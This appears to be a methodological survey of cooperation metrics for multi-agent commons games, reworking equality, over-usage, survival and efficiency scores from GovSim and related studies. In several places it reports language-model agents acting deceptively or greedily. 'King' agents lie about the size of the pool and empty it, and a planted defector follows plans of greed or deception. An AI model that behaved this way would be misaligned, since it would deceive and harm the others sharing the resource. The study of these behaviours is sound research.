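E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The numerator adds up the differences between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice. For example, three agents with returns of 4, 4 and 4 have the same total, 12, as three agents with returns of 10, 1 and 1. In the first group, every difference is zero, so equality is 1. In the second, the differences are 9, 9 and 0, which add up to 36 when each pair is counted twice. The denominator is 2 × 3 × 12 = 72, so equality is 1 − 36/72 = 0.5.

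If one agent in a group of N takes all the reward, equality is 1/N rather than zero, so it is 0.33 for three agents and 0.08 for twelve. Scores from groups of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. The formula also fails when agents can lose reward, because equality can then fall below zero. For example, returns of 3, 3 and −4 give an equality of −1.33.

Equality also depends on whether researchers calculate it before or after averaging returns over episodes. If the three agents with returns of 10, 1 and 1 take turns receiving the 10, equality is 0.5 in every episode, but over three episodes each agent averages 4 and equality is 1.

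Equality also doesn't measure how much there was to share. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran part of the GovSim fishery in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. Their groups of five GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month, but scored a perfect 1 for equality because each agent had caught 20 tons.

Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

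S = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N

where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i receives a positive reward. If agents gather apples at a steady rate throughout a 1,000-step episode, S is about 500. If they gather steadily but strip the trees by step 500, S is about 250.

A higher score isn't always better. Agents that leave the apples alone until step 900 and then take them all score about 950 and leave nothing behind. The score also doesn't reflect how much an agent collects, so an agent that finds only one apple, at step 900, has a tᵢ of 900. Because the score is only indirect evidence of whether the stock lasted, an evaluator who can observe the stock should measure it directly.

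Peace is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to serving a time-out after a rival has hit them with a beam:

P = (N × T − total steps spent in time-out) / T

With twelve agents and no hits, P is 12. If agents score 120 hits in 1,000 steps and each hit removes the target for 25 steps, the group loses 3,000 agent-steps and P falls to 9.

### The 2017 commons experiment

Perolat and colleagues introduced these measures to describe what happened when self-interested agents learned to harvest apples from a shared orchard. The agents moved around a grid, and each could see 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. They could step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a time-out beam. They earned reward only by picking apples. Firing the beam took time but carried no other penalty. An agent hit by the beam could not pick apples for 25 steps but lost nothing else.

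The chance that an apple grew back depended on how many others remained within two squares. With more than four nearby apples, an empty spot had a 10% chance of refilling at each step, so regrowth took about ten steps on average. With three or four the chance was 5%, and with one or two it was 1%, an average wait of 100 steps. With none, nothing grew until the next episode. A patch could therefore recover quickly from light picking, but heavy picking slowed regrowth and could stop it.

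Each agent learned separately by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates Q(s, a). The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the course of training. The agents did not share rewards or communicate, and their training did not reward restraint for its own sake.

As a check, the researchers first trained one agent alone on a small map. Its return rose steadily, and it came close to the best possible harvesting route. The learning algorithm could therefore discover sustainable harvesting when no other agent was there to take the apples left behind.

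Groups of agents went through three phases in training. The researchers call the first phase naïvety, and it lasted about 900 episodes. Agents wandered about and picked the apples they came across, the orchard stayed full, and efficiency was close to its peak. The agents gradually learned to head for dense patches. They also stopped firing their beams, which gained them nothing, so peace rose, but sustainability was already falling.

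The second phase, tragedy, began once the agents had become good at harvesting. They picked apples faster than the apples grew back, and at the worst point they stripped the orchard about halfway through an episode. Sustainability dropped sharply, and efficiency fell to less than half its starting level. The peace measure had been rising as the collapse approached, so it was no use as a warning.

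The third phase, maturity, began after about 1,500 episodes. Efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their levels before the tragedy, while peace fell throughout. The agents had learned to hit a rival near a scarce apple and take it themselves, and they later did this even when apples were plentiful. Because several agents were in time-out at any moment, fewer were picking apples, and the orchard lasted the whole episode.

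The agents had learned to attack each other, which benefited the orchard by accident. A control run supports this explanation. When the researchers disabled the beam, sustainability ended considerably lower and agents often exhausted the apples before the episode was over. A reader who saw only efficiency and sustainability would probably conclude that the agents had learned to hold back.

More fighting is not necessarily better for the group. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did, so selfish agents would all use it. But the average return was highest when seven agents didn't use it. Neither a high nor a low value of peace is good in itself, so the measure is best used to describe how a group reached its outcome.

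Two further experiments show where inequality came from. In the first, only one of twelve agents could fire a beam. That agent guarded a small territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more apples than the others, which mostly exhausted the rest of the map. In the second, all agents had beams and the researchers varied the walls. Inequality was greatest when each region was walled off with a single entrance, because one agent could then keep the others out.

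The first agent to learn this strategy took the largest share. Its advantage eventually disappeared when the four regions were equally rich, but lasted when apples were denser in one region than in the others. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the equality score of a single episode, so they also need to track which agent gets the largest share in each episode.

### How over-usage can miss a collapse

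GovSim comes with an action measure called over-usage, which Piatti and colleagues describe as the percentage of actions that exceed the sustainability threshold. Their formula is

over-usage = number of catches with r > f / (N × m)

where r is one agent's catch in one month, f is that month's threshold, N is the number of agents and m is the number of months the stock survived.

The formula compares one agent's catch with a threshold meant for the whole group, which is 50 tons for a full lake. Five agents who take 20 tons each empty the lake, but over-usage is zero because no agent took more than 50 tons. The table gives six possible first months, each starting from a full lake. The third column replaces the group's threshold with an equal share of it, 10 tons per agent.

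| Catches of the five agents | Over-usage as printed | Agents above an equal share | Total catch ÷ threshold | Equality | Lake next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.2 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 0% | 100% | 1.1 | 1.00 | 90 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0% | 100% | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 20% | 20% | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
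| 25, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.64 | 100 |

The published results cannot have come from the printed formula. At most one agent can take more than half the fish in the lake in any month, so under that formula a group of five can never score above 20%. But ten of the thirteen models in the main results of Piatti and colleagues score higher, up to 47%.

Curvo and colleagues appear to have used an equal share in their calculation. Their GPT-4o-mini groups caught 20 tons per agent and scored 100% for over-usage, but the printed formula gives zero for those catches. An agent running the same model also caught 20 tons when its partners left plenty of fish, so the agents in these groups were probably not requesting more than 50 tons and receiving less. In groups of three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, which were more restrained, every run lasted one month and over-usage was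 exactly 60%, or three agents in five.

An equal share does not explain the 2024 figures, though. Groups of Claude-3 Haiku agents emptied the resource in the first month of every run, and Piatti and colleagues report over-usage of 35.7% with no variation between runs. A one-month run has five catches, so a score calculated as a percentage of catches would be a multiple of 20%. Unless the table contains an error, the calculation must have divided by something else. Over-usage figures therefore can't safely be compared between the two studies, and the finding that agents overuse the resource by 22% more without communication is best treated as less precise than it looks.

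Even with an equal share, over-usage depends on how many agents take too much, not how much they take. In the table, five agents who each take one ton too many score 100% but barely reduce the fish stock. One agent who takes 60 tons while the others take their fair share destroys the stock, and the group scores 20%. Similarly, when Curvo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, its groups lasted 1.3 months on average with over-usage of only 17%. Their equality was 0.32, not far above the minimum of 0.2 for five agents, so one agent had probably taken most of the fish.

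Piatti and colleagues found a similar effect when they let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit. Compared with ordinary groups, over-usage rose only from 10.8% to 15.7%, but equality fell from 0.94 to 0.72 and the average catch per agent fell from 66 units to 35.

Dividing the group's total catch by the threshold avoids both problems, because any value above 1 means that the stock will shrink. The ratio also shows when a group catches less than it sustainably could. In the 2025 study, every GPT-4-turbo group and every GPT-4o group lasted the full year with zero over-usage, so they would have scored as equally cooperative on a measure of restraint alone. But the GPT-4-turbo agents caught 120 tons each, the most that the lake could sustain, while the GPT-4o agents caught 71.

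### Over-usage when one agent has more power

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, used the equal-share version to find out who was responsible for overuse in groups with unequal power. The measure is

per-capita over-usage = number of withdrawals with z > f/n / (n × m)

where z is one agent's withdrawal in one round, f is the group's threshold for that round, n is the number of agents and m is the number of rounds completed. The main addition is to calculate it separately for the powerful agent and for the others.

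Four copies of a language model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. The group can take $60 from a full pool, or $15 each, and the pool will still refill. An agent earns a third of every dollar it takes, and each dollar left in the pool pays every agent a quarter of a dollar. Taking a dollar therefore earns an agent slightly more in the current round but reduces the group's total earnings by two-thirds of a dollar.

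In the equal version, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30. In the boss version, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same limit. A king also chooses last but may take everything that remains. In the final version, the king first tells the others how large the pool is, and may lie.

Borah ran eleven models five times in each version of the game. Compared with the equal game, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. Replacing the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made little difference in the two models Borah checked, so the declines probably did not come only from models imitating stories about tyrants.

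The table gives per-capita over-usage by role for four of the models, with the share of runs that lasted.

| Model | Workers | Boss | Runs that lasted | Peasants | King | Runs that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6% | 8.3% | 100% | 0.6% | 63.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 7.8% | 100% | 100% | 63.7% | 70.3% | 0% |
| o3 | 37.6% | 25.2% | 40% | 67.8% | 55.8% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 90.0% | 0% | 0.0% | 100% | 0% |

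The GPT-4o-mini groups with a king show why it is useful to measure leaders and subordinates separately. No peasant ever took more than its share, but the king emptied the pool in the first round. Averaged over all four agents, the rate of taking more than one's share would have been 25%, which could also describe a group in which every agent did so occasionally. In o3's groups, by contrast, the subordinates exceeded their share more often than the boss or king did.

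An agent can score high on over-usage without the pool being depleted. GPT-5's bosses took more than an equal share in every round, but their workers took so little that the pool lasted in all five runs. The high over-usage there reflected unequal division. Across the eleven models, the pool collapsed sooner when the leader took a larger fraction of what the others had left in the pool (a correlation of −0.86). This is partly true by construction, since a leader who takes everything ends the game.

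In the equal game, groups of Llama-3.3-70B scored 8.3%, equivalent to one round in twelve. Their total payoff of $920 is exactly what four agents would earn by taking $15 each for eleven rounds and then emptying the pool in the last. Emptying the pool is harmless when the game is about to end, but not in a fishery that people mean to keep using, so evaluators should report the final round separately. Another table in the paper contradicts these figures, listing no overuse by any agent in the equal game.

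### What to report

Du and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023 and found "in general little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness". Nearly every study of agents with mixed motives reported the group's total or average return. Only a few other measures, such as sustainability and equality, appeared in several studies. The rest were specific to one game or to the mechanism being tested, such as the waste cleared in Clean-up, the share of collected coins that matched the agent's own colour in a coin-collecting game, the distance agents kept from each other, or how often they gave each other gifts. The reviewers called for a standard set of measures for use across games.

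Later work has only partly standardized how cooperation is measured. Studies of language-model agents now often start from the GovSim measures. Curvo and colleagues applied them to the fishery and inverted two of them, efficiency and total gain, for a game about clearing away trash. But the same name can still refer to different quantities. Borah kept GovSim's formula for efficiency, which rises as agents take more, up to the sustainable total. In Borah's game, however, the group earns more by leaving money in the pool, so in the equal version GPT-4o had a higher total payoff than GPT-5 ($1,052 against $925) but a lower efficiency (0.81 against 1.00). Other studies from 2026, such as those of the energy commons and the collective-risk game, built measures around their own rules.

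Until researchers agree on a standard, a short list covers most of the failures described above:

- The cooperation rate or average contribution, with the definition of a cooperative choice, calculated for each run before averaging. It tells the reader what the agents did, which no outcome measure can.
- The group's total reward and every agent's return, along with equality. The total alone would hide the difference between 4, 4, 4 and 10, 1, 1, and equality alone would give full marks to a group that shared a collapse evenly.
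- In a commons, the total catch divided by the sustainability threshold in each round. Where agents differ in power, per-capita over-usage by role should accompany it.
- Punishments or time-outs, if the game allows them, with a breakdown by target. Without them, the last phase of the 2017 experiment looks like restraint.
- A direct record of how long the resource and the members lasted, since the timing of rewards is only an indirect sign of either.

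Researchers should also publish the formula they actually used and each agent's actions in each round. With each agent's catch, anyone could have recalculated GovSim's over-usage in a few minutes.

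## Measuring whether the group survives

GovSim reports a survival time and a survival rate. If h(t) is the stock in month t and C is the collapse level of 5 units, the survival time of a run is

m = the last month t in which h(t) > C

and the survival rate is

q = number of runs with m = 12 / number of runs

Every run starts with a full stock, so m is at least 1 even if the group empties the lake at the first opportunity. Survival time reported as a percentage of the horizon is therefore never zero. In *Theory of Scene*, groups using one of the prompts have a survival score of 8.3% in a scenario about river pollution. All of those runs ended in the first round, but a reader could take the score to mean that one run in twelve lasted to the end.

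Average survival time as a percentage of the horizon can differ widely from the survival rate, which is the share of runs that last the full horizon. In the 2024 GovSim study, GPT-4o groups lasted 9.3 of 12 months on average, or 78% of the horizon, but only 53.3% of the runs lasted all 12 months.

### What ends a run

When agents can die, researchers must also decide whether a death ends the run. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a fishery in which each agent eats a fixed amount every round and starves if its savings fall below zero. The count ends when the stock collapses or the first agent starves. In other simulations, an episode continues until every agent has died, so its length measures how long the last survivor lived.

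Suppose five agents share a lake for 12 rounds. The stock never collapses, but three agents die, in rounds 3, 6 and 9.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rounds until the resource collapses | 12 (no collapse) |
| Rounds until the first death | 3 |
| Rounds with at least one survivor | 12 |
| Average rounds per agent | 8.4 |
| Agents alive at the end | 2 of 5 |

This run scores the same under the first-death rule as one in which all five agents die in round 3, and the same under the last-survivor rule as one in which nobody dies. The average, (3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 12)/5, falls between those two scores but doesn't show whether the deaths came early or late. If researchers publish the round in which each agent died, readers can calculate all of these measures. Rehm's separate count of runs without starvation serves a similar purpose.

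The first-death rule also gives low scores to two opposite failures. In the fishery of Gupta and colleagues, groups of smaller models overfished and collapsed early when the fish reproduced slowly. When the fish reproduced quickly, some groups of smaller models that had started with altruistic norms, such as preserving the lake for future generations, caught too little and starved. Researchers therefore need to record why each run ended as well as when.

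### Runs that outlast the experiment

If a group is still surviving when researchers stop a run at a fixed time limit, they learn only that it lasted at least that long. Statisticians call such an observation censored. With a limit of 12 months, a group that would have collapsed in month 13 gets the same score as one that would have lasted for centuries. Mean survival time therefore understates the differences among long-lived groups.

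Gupta and colleagues stopped their language-model runs at 50 rounds, partly to save money and partly because most groups in preliminary runs had collapsed by about then. They ran each condition ten times. In the lake with fast-growing fish, groups of DeepSeek-R1 often reached the limit, while groups of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds. The mean survival time of DeepSeek-R1 groups was significantly longer than that of every other model's groups. Because no run could last more than 50 rounds, the limit probably made this lead look smaller than it was, and it may have hidden differences among the DeepSeek-R1 groups.

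A survival curve shows more than the mean because it gives, for each month, the share of runs in which the stock is still above the collapse level. For example, two populations might each play ten runs. In population A, five runs collapse in the first month and five last all year. In population B, five runs last six months and five last seven.

| Share of runs still going | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 6 | Month 7 | Month 12 |
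|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Population B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Both populations have a mean survival time of 6.5 months, but groups in A fail immediately or not at all, while groups in B always deplete the stock by the middle of the year. The curve contains all the information in the mean, which is the sum of the curve's monthly shares.

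Sometimes a run stops early for a reason unrelated to the game, such as a computer failure. The Kaplan–Meier method handles this by calculating, for each round, the share of runs still under observation that survive it, and multiplying these shares. Suppose two of ten runs collapse in round 3, a computer failure stops two others in round 4, and one of the remaining six collapses in round 5. The estimated survival rate after round 5 is 8/10 × 5/6, or 67%. Counting the two interrupted runs as collapses would give 50%, and discarding them would give 63%. The log-rank test, which compares two survival curves, also allows for interrupted, or censored, runs.

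### The 2024 GovSim results

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each of three scenarios: the fishery, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. The resource follows the same arithmetic in all three. The table gives the results for the 13 models in their main comparison. The intervals and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | 95% interval for the survival rate | Mean survival time (months) | Mean for the runs that collapsed |
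|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 30–75% | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 25–70% | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 20–64% | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 7–45% | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 1–30% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Eight other models | 0 of 15 each | 0–20% | 1.0–1.8 | 1.0–1.8 |

Average survival time can be misleading here, as in the example above. GPT-4-turbo groups lasted 6.6 months on average, but the runs that collapsed lasted only three months on average, and the rest lasted the full year.

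The intervals are wide because each model had only 15 runs. GPT-4o's survival rate of 53.3% was the highest in the study, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. GPT-4o survived in one more run than Claude-3 Opus, which survived in one more than GPT-4-turbo, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. Even a model that failed in all 15 runs might have a true survival rate of up to 20%.

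The three scenarios also differed in difficulty. Models generally did best in the fishery, and when Curvo and colleagues later reran it, every GPT-4o group lasted the full year. A pooled rate of 53.3% may therefore describe none of the three scenarios well.

Small samples also make it hard to test whether a change in the game affects survival. When Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to established groups of GPT-4o agents, survival fell from 8 of 15 runs (53.3%) to 5 of 15 (33.3%). If the newcomer had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large nearly half the time. The large falls in equality and average catch are better evidence that the newcomer did harm.

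Researchers would need roughly 90 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 53% to 33%. At the 2024 price of about $5 for a full GPT-4o run, that would have cost around $450 per condition.

### GovSim runs with newer models

Some later models have done much better. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) used groups of four agents instead of five. Cooperative groups of GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini lasted all 12 rounds in every run, with no over-usage, so the 2024 finding that no model could reliably sustain the resource is out of date. These groups were cautious, and each agent collected 120 units over the run when the resource could have sustained 150. Llama-3.1-405B groups lasted to the end in 80% of runs and Mistral-Large groups in 33%. The paper does not state how many runs each figure represents, so readers cannot calculate intervals.

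The researchers then made one of the four agents uncooperative. Another model wrote that agent a plan for one of six behaviours, such as greed, deception or panic buying, and revised the plan after each round. Averaged over the six behaviours, the survival rate fell to 20% for GPT-5-mini and to zero for GPT-4.1-mini, with mean survival times of 6.0 and 5.2 rounds.

A group can survive one uncooperative agent. In a sample plan, a greedy agent takes 25 units a round from a stock of 100. The other three agents could still keep the stock full by taking eight units each, which would bring the total taken to 49. Survival in this test therefore depends partly on whether the other agents are able and willing to make up for the defector.

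*Theory of Scene* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Its main experiments used groups of five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which could not communicate and had extended reasoning switched off. They ran 50 games for each prompt in each scenario. With a standard prompt to reason about the situation and then act, groups lasted an average of 5.6 rounds in the fishery, 2.6 in the pasture and 1.4 in the pollution scenario. The arithmetic was the same in all three, so the fourfold difference came from how the researchers described the resource.

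The paper's own prompt tells each agent to work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource. With this prompt, the averages rose to 11.9, 8.6 and 10.1 rounds. A survival score therefore depends on the prompt and rules as well as the model, so a newer model will not necessarily score higher than GPT-4o did in 2024.

Group size also affects survival. The researchers increased the population from 5 to 100 agents while keeping the resource at 100 units. With 100 agents, an equal share of the sustainable catch is half a unit, but agents can only take whole units, so half of them must take one unit and the other half nothing to reach the full sustainable catch. At 50 agents, almost all groups using the six comparison prompts collapsed early, while groups using the paper's own prompt still lasted more than half the 12 rounds.

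### The last round and the single bad round

If agents know which round is the last, the plan with the highest total catch empties the resource in that round. In the GovSim fishery, that plan over 12 months is to catch 50 tons a month for 11 months and all 100 in the last, for a total of 650. A group that takes 50 tons every month catches 600 and leaves a full lake that nobody will use.

If a group catches 50 tons a month and then empties the lake in month k, it catches 50(k + 1) tons in total. A group that empties the lake in the first month catches only 100 tons. Waiting until month 11 raises the total to 600 tons, as much as a group catches by fishing sustainably all year, yet GovSim counts the run as a failure. Emptying the lake in month 12 doesn't lower GovSim's survival time, because the stock was still above the collapse level when the month began. This plan yields the largest possible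 total, 650 tons, but an evaluator who checked the lake after the final catch would wrongly record a collapse.

GovSim's original prompt reduces this problem by telling agents to maximise their income over many months without saying how many. In *Theory of Scene*, the agents knew how long the game would last, and the researchers also ran games of 120 rounds. In the fishery, groups using the paper's own prompt kept the lake full until the end of the game and then emptied it, while groups using two of the comparison prompts lost the lake earlier. Both kinds of group ended with an empty lake, but the survival curves show which ones emptied it only once the remaining fish had no value.

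Groups did worse in the other two scenarios. Half the groups using the paper's own prompt had collapsed by round 12 in the pasture scenario and by round 28 in the pollution scenario. In ordinary rounds, the agents took almost exactly the sustainable half of the resource. Groups collapsed in a single round, when the agents divided the whole resource among themselves instead of half of it. In a group of five with a full stock, each agent would take 20 units instead of 10.

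If only four agents had made this mistake, they would have taken 80 units and the fifth 10. The remaining 10 units would have grown to 20, and the group might have recovered. The mistake destroys a full stock only if all five agents make it in the same round. That would be very unlikely if their errors were independent, but the agents were copies of one model reading almost the same prompt.

A short test can easily miss a rare mistake of this kind. Suppose the chance of a fatal round is constant. If half the groups in the pollution scenario collapse by round 28, that chance is about 2.4% per round. About 74% of groups would then last 12 rounds, but only 5% would last 120. Under the same assumption, groups in the 12-round games would survive for an average of 74% of the rounds in the pasture scenario and 88% in the pollution scenario. The reported figures are 72.0% and 84.5%, so a constant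 risk fits them fairly well.

A group's collapse would be hard to predict from its cooperation rate. A group that harvests sustainably for 27 rounds and destroys the stock in the 28th has acted cooperatively in 96% of its rounds.

### Recovery after a shock

A group can survive a shock but remain much worse off. Cooperative resilience is the ability to keep or regain good group outcomes after a disruption. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared the cooperative resilience of groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents.

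The players harvested apples in a version of the 2017 apple commons with six trees. A tree disappeared for good if someone took its last apple. A bot that harvested unsustainably was present throughout. Shocks occurred one, two or three times per episode. Each shock hit every tree with more than one apple and removed each apple with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. These settings gave nine scenarios, which the groups played in a fixed order of increasing difficulty.

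The researchers tracked four indicators: the number of apples, the number of trees, the equality of consumption, and satiation, which reflects how long agents wait between apples. They divided each indicator by its value in an undisturbed baseline. If the shock comes at time t_d, the decline lasts D steps and the recovery lasts R steps, the score for one indicator is

ρ = (t_d + F × D + G × R) / (t_d + D + R)

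where F and G are the average ratios to the baseline during the decline and the recovery. For example, suppose a shock comes at step 100 of a 250-step episode. The number of apples averages 60% of the baseline during 50 steps of decline and 80% during 100 steps of recovery. The score is (100 + 30 + 80)/250, or 0.84.

The paper defines F and G as integrals, or totals over time, but the researchers probably meant averages. They say that a score of 1 means matching the baseline, yet using totals would give this example a score of 38.4.

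The formula assigns the maximum score to the time before the shock, so a late shock lowers the overall score less. Scores are comparable only between groups that faced the same schedule of shocks.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four indicator scores, which gives extra weight to low values. If three indicators score 0.9 and the fourth scores 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.75 but the harmonic mean is 0.6. A group therefore can't fully make up for losing its trees by sharing the remaining apples equally.

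The choice of baseline can change which group looks more resilient. Suppose one group normally keeps 40 apples on the trees and has 20 after a shock, while another normally keeps 10 and has 8. The first group retains 50% of its own baseline and the second retains 80%, so the second looks more resilient. Against a shared baseline of 25 apples, the first scores 80% and the second 32%, so the ranking reverses. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used a shared baseline, the median across their four kinds of group, to make the comparison fair. Their scores therefore reflect both how well a group normally manages the trees and how it responds to shocks.

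Human groups scored higher than GPT-4 groups across the scenarios, and their scores stayed high as the shocks became more severe. Talking improved their scores only modestly. GPT-4 groups without communication did much worse as the shocks intensified. Communication helped GPT-4 groups at every level of disruption, but their scores still fell sharply when shocks were both frequent and severe.

People and GPT-4 agents had similar equality and satiation, but people left more apples and trees. The researchers suggest that people avoided taking the last apple from a tree, whereas GPT-4 agents tended to take it. Because GPT-4 agents usually used up all the apples within 250 steps, the researchers ran a longer 1,000-step test with people only. Apples regrew more slowly in this test, but about 60% of the trees survived on average.

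GPT-4 was already an old model by the end of 2025, so newer agents may do better. Because every group played the scenarios in the same order, practice may have offset some of the effect of harsher shocks.

### Combining measures into one score

Kulshreshtha and colleagues combine their measures into a single "system health" score:

H = 100 × (survival time + survival rate + gain + (1 − inequality) + (1 − over-usage)) / 5

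The score weights five measures equally, after dividing each by its maximum. Two of them, survival time and survival rate, measure how long the resource lasts, so survival makes up two-fifths of the score. Gain also tends to rise with survival, since agents can't collect anything after a collapse.

A score that includes both survival time and survival rate gives the last round too much weight. Suppose every run lasts 11 rounds instead of 1, and the other measures stay the same. Survival time rises from 1/12 to 11/12, which adds 16.7 points to the score. If every run then lasts one more round, survival time reaches 1 and the survival rate jumps from 0 to 1, which adds 21.7 points, more than the previous ten rounds combined. An evaluator who wants a single score could avoid this by including only survival time.

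A composite can also give a failed group a respectable score. Suppose four agents take 25 units each and empty the resource in the first round. Their catches are equal, so they get full marks for equality. If the maximum gain is 120, the group scores 26 out of 100 with the equal-share version of over-usage and 46 with GovSim's printed formula, which gives zero over-usage.

The published health scores do not match the formula. For GPT-5-mini groups with an uncooperative member, the table gives a survival time of 6.0 rounds, a survival rate of 0.2, a gain of 55.1, inequality of 0.2 and over-usage of 17.4%. With a maximum gain of 120, the highest in the table, the formula gives a health score of about 56, but the printed score is 23.2. Cooperative groups of Mistral-7B, which lasted only one round on average, have a printed score of 64.0, but the formula gives about 35. The formula therefore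 reverses the printed ranking of these two sets of groups.

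## Computing the best cooperative outcome

The same share of the best possible result can be a success in one game and a failure in another. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in nine social dilemmas, first on each agent's own reward and then with increasing amounts of reward sharing. In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone but needs partners to mine gold. Selfish agents, which trained only on their own reward, earned 446, or 60% of the 741 that the best groups earned. In Clean Up, selfish agents earned nothing. A group that earns 60% of the best result has therefore done much better than selfish agents in Clean Up, but no better in Coop Mining.

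A score therefore needs both a selfish and a cooperative baseline:

score = (group's result − selfish baseline) / (cooperative baseline − selfish baseline)

The score is 0 for a group that does no better than selfish agents and 1 for a group that does as well as possible. If the two baselines are close together, small errors in either can change the score a lot. In a *SocialJax* game based on the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents earned 144 on average and the best groups earned 260, so a group that earned 202 would score 0.5. But the selfish result had a standard deviation of 40 between training runs. Raising that baseline by 40 would reduce the group's score to 0.24, and lowering it by 40 would increase the score to 0.63.

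A selfish baseline alone shows only that a group beat the minimum. Guo and colleagues wrote a greedy policy for their version of Harvest with hidden rules, which eats apples as soon as possible. All eight language models they tested earned more than this policy, but only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol clearly beat it. Without a cooperative baseline, readers can't tell whether Claude's teams gained most of what restraint could have earned them or only a little. A scripted baseline is easy to write but also arbitrary, since a trained selfish agent might find apples faster or slower than the script.

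### The GovSim fishery, worked through

GovSim divides a group's total catch by 600 tons, the result of catching 50 tons a month for 12 months, and caps the score at 100%. But a group that takes 50 tons a month until month 12 and then empties the lake catches 650, and no plan can beat that. The total catch cannot exceed the fish that were there at the start plus the fish that grow back. The lake starts with 100 tons and regrows 11 times between the first catch and the last. If the group leaves s tons in the lake, the stock grows by s tons when s is 50 or less and by 100 − s when it is more, so it never grows by more than 50. The maximum is therefore

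100 + 11 × 50 = 650 tons

To find the selfish baseline, suppose the agents know which month is the last and reason backwards. In month 12, all five take as much as they can and get about a fifth of the lake each. In month 11, taking an extra ton leaves at most two fewer tons in the lake the next month, and the agent would have received only a fifth of those, or 0.4 tons. Every agent therefore takes all it can in month 11 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so the agents empty the lake in the first month and catch 100 tons in total.

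GovSim's own prompt does not include the number of months, so selfish agents might do better with it. They can still get stuck emptying the lake, because no agent gains by holding back while the others take everything.

Piatti and colleagues report that GPT-4o agents gained a mean of 66 tons each, or 330 tons for the group, across three scenarios that use the same arithmetic. The table shows scores for this result and three others.

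| Group | Total catch | Share of 600 | Share of 650 | From selfish to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empties the lake in month 1 | 100 | 17% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 average | 330 | 55% | 51% | 42% |
| Catches 50 every month | 600 | 100% | 92% | 91% |
| Catches 50 a month, then everything in month 12 | 650 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Several models in the 2024 study had an efficiency of about 17%, which is what a group gets for destroying the resource at the first opportunity. A group that follows the last plan in the table but empties the lake a month early still gets an efficiency of 100%, although GovSim counts its run as a collapse. Sampling error matters more than the choice between 600 and 650. The published 95% interval for GPT-4o's gain is about 51 to 81 tons per agent, which puts its figure in the last column between 29% and 55%.

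### Calculating the optimum from a formula

A formula costs almost nothing to use, but one is available only when the resource follows a simple rule. In the fishery of Gupta and colleagues, the stock that remains after each harvest, R, grows by

r × R × (1 − R/K)

where K is the most the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. Growth is fastest when R is half of K, at rK/4 per round. For example, if K is 100 tons and r is 0.6, the rate in their fast-growing lake, the group can take 15 tons a round indefinitely.

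Gupta and colleagues define efficiency as the catch in each round divided by this optimal harvest, averaged over rounds. Unlike GovSim's efficiency, theirs can exceed 1, which they interpret as overharvesting that leads to collapse. In the example lake, a group that takes 30 tons a round has an efficiency of 2 but leaves less than 2 tons of fish after five rounds. A reader used to GovSim's measure could mistake an efficiency of 2 for an excellent result.

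A value above 1 can also be harmless. A group that starts with a full lake can take 50 tons at once without harming later growth, because fish grow fastest when 50 tons remain. Its efficiency in that round is 3.3. Over 50 rounds, the largest possible catch is 100 + 49 × 15, or 835 tons, which gives an average efficiency of 1.11. Evaluators can check the stock to tell whether a high value is harmless.

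A formula also doesn't show whether learning agents can reach the optimum. *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues, 2020) simulates four controllers that draw water from a shared plant. The plant starts with 0.5 units of water and gains a fixed amount at each step, while each open valve removes 0.025 units. An episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the water runs out. If the plant gains 0.05 units a step, the controllers can supply about 50 units over the episode by keeping two valves open at a time. If they keep all four open, the plant runs dry after ten steps and they supply only 1 unit.

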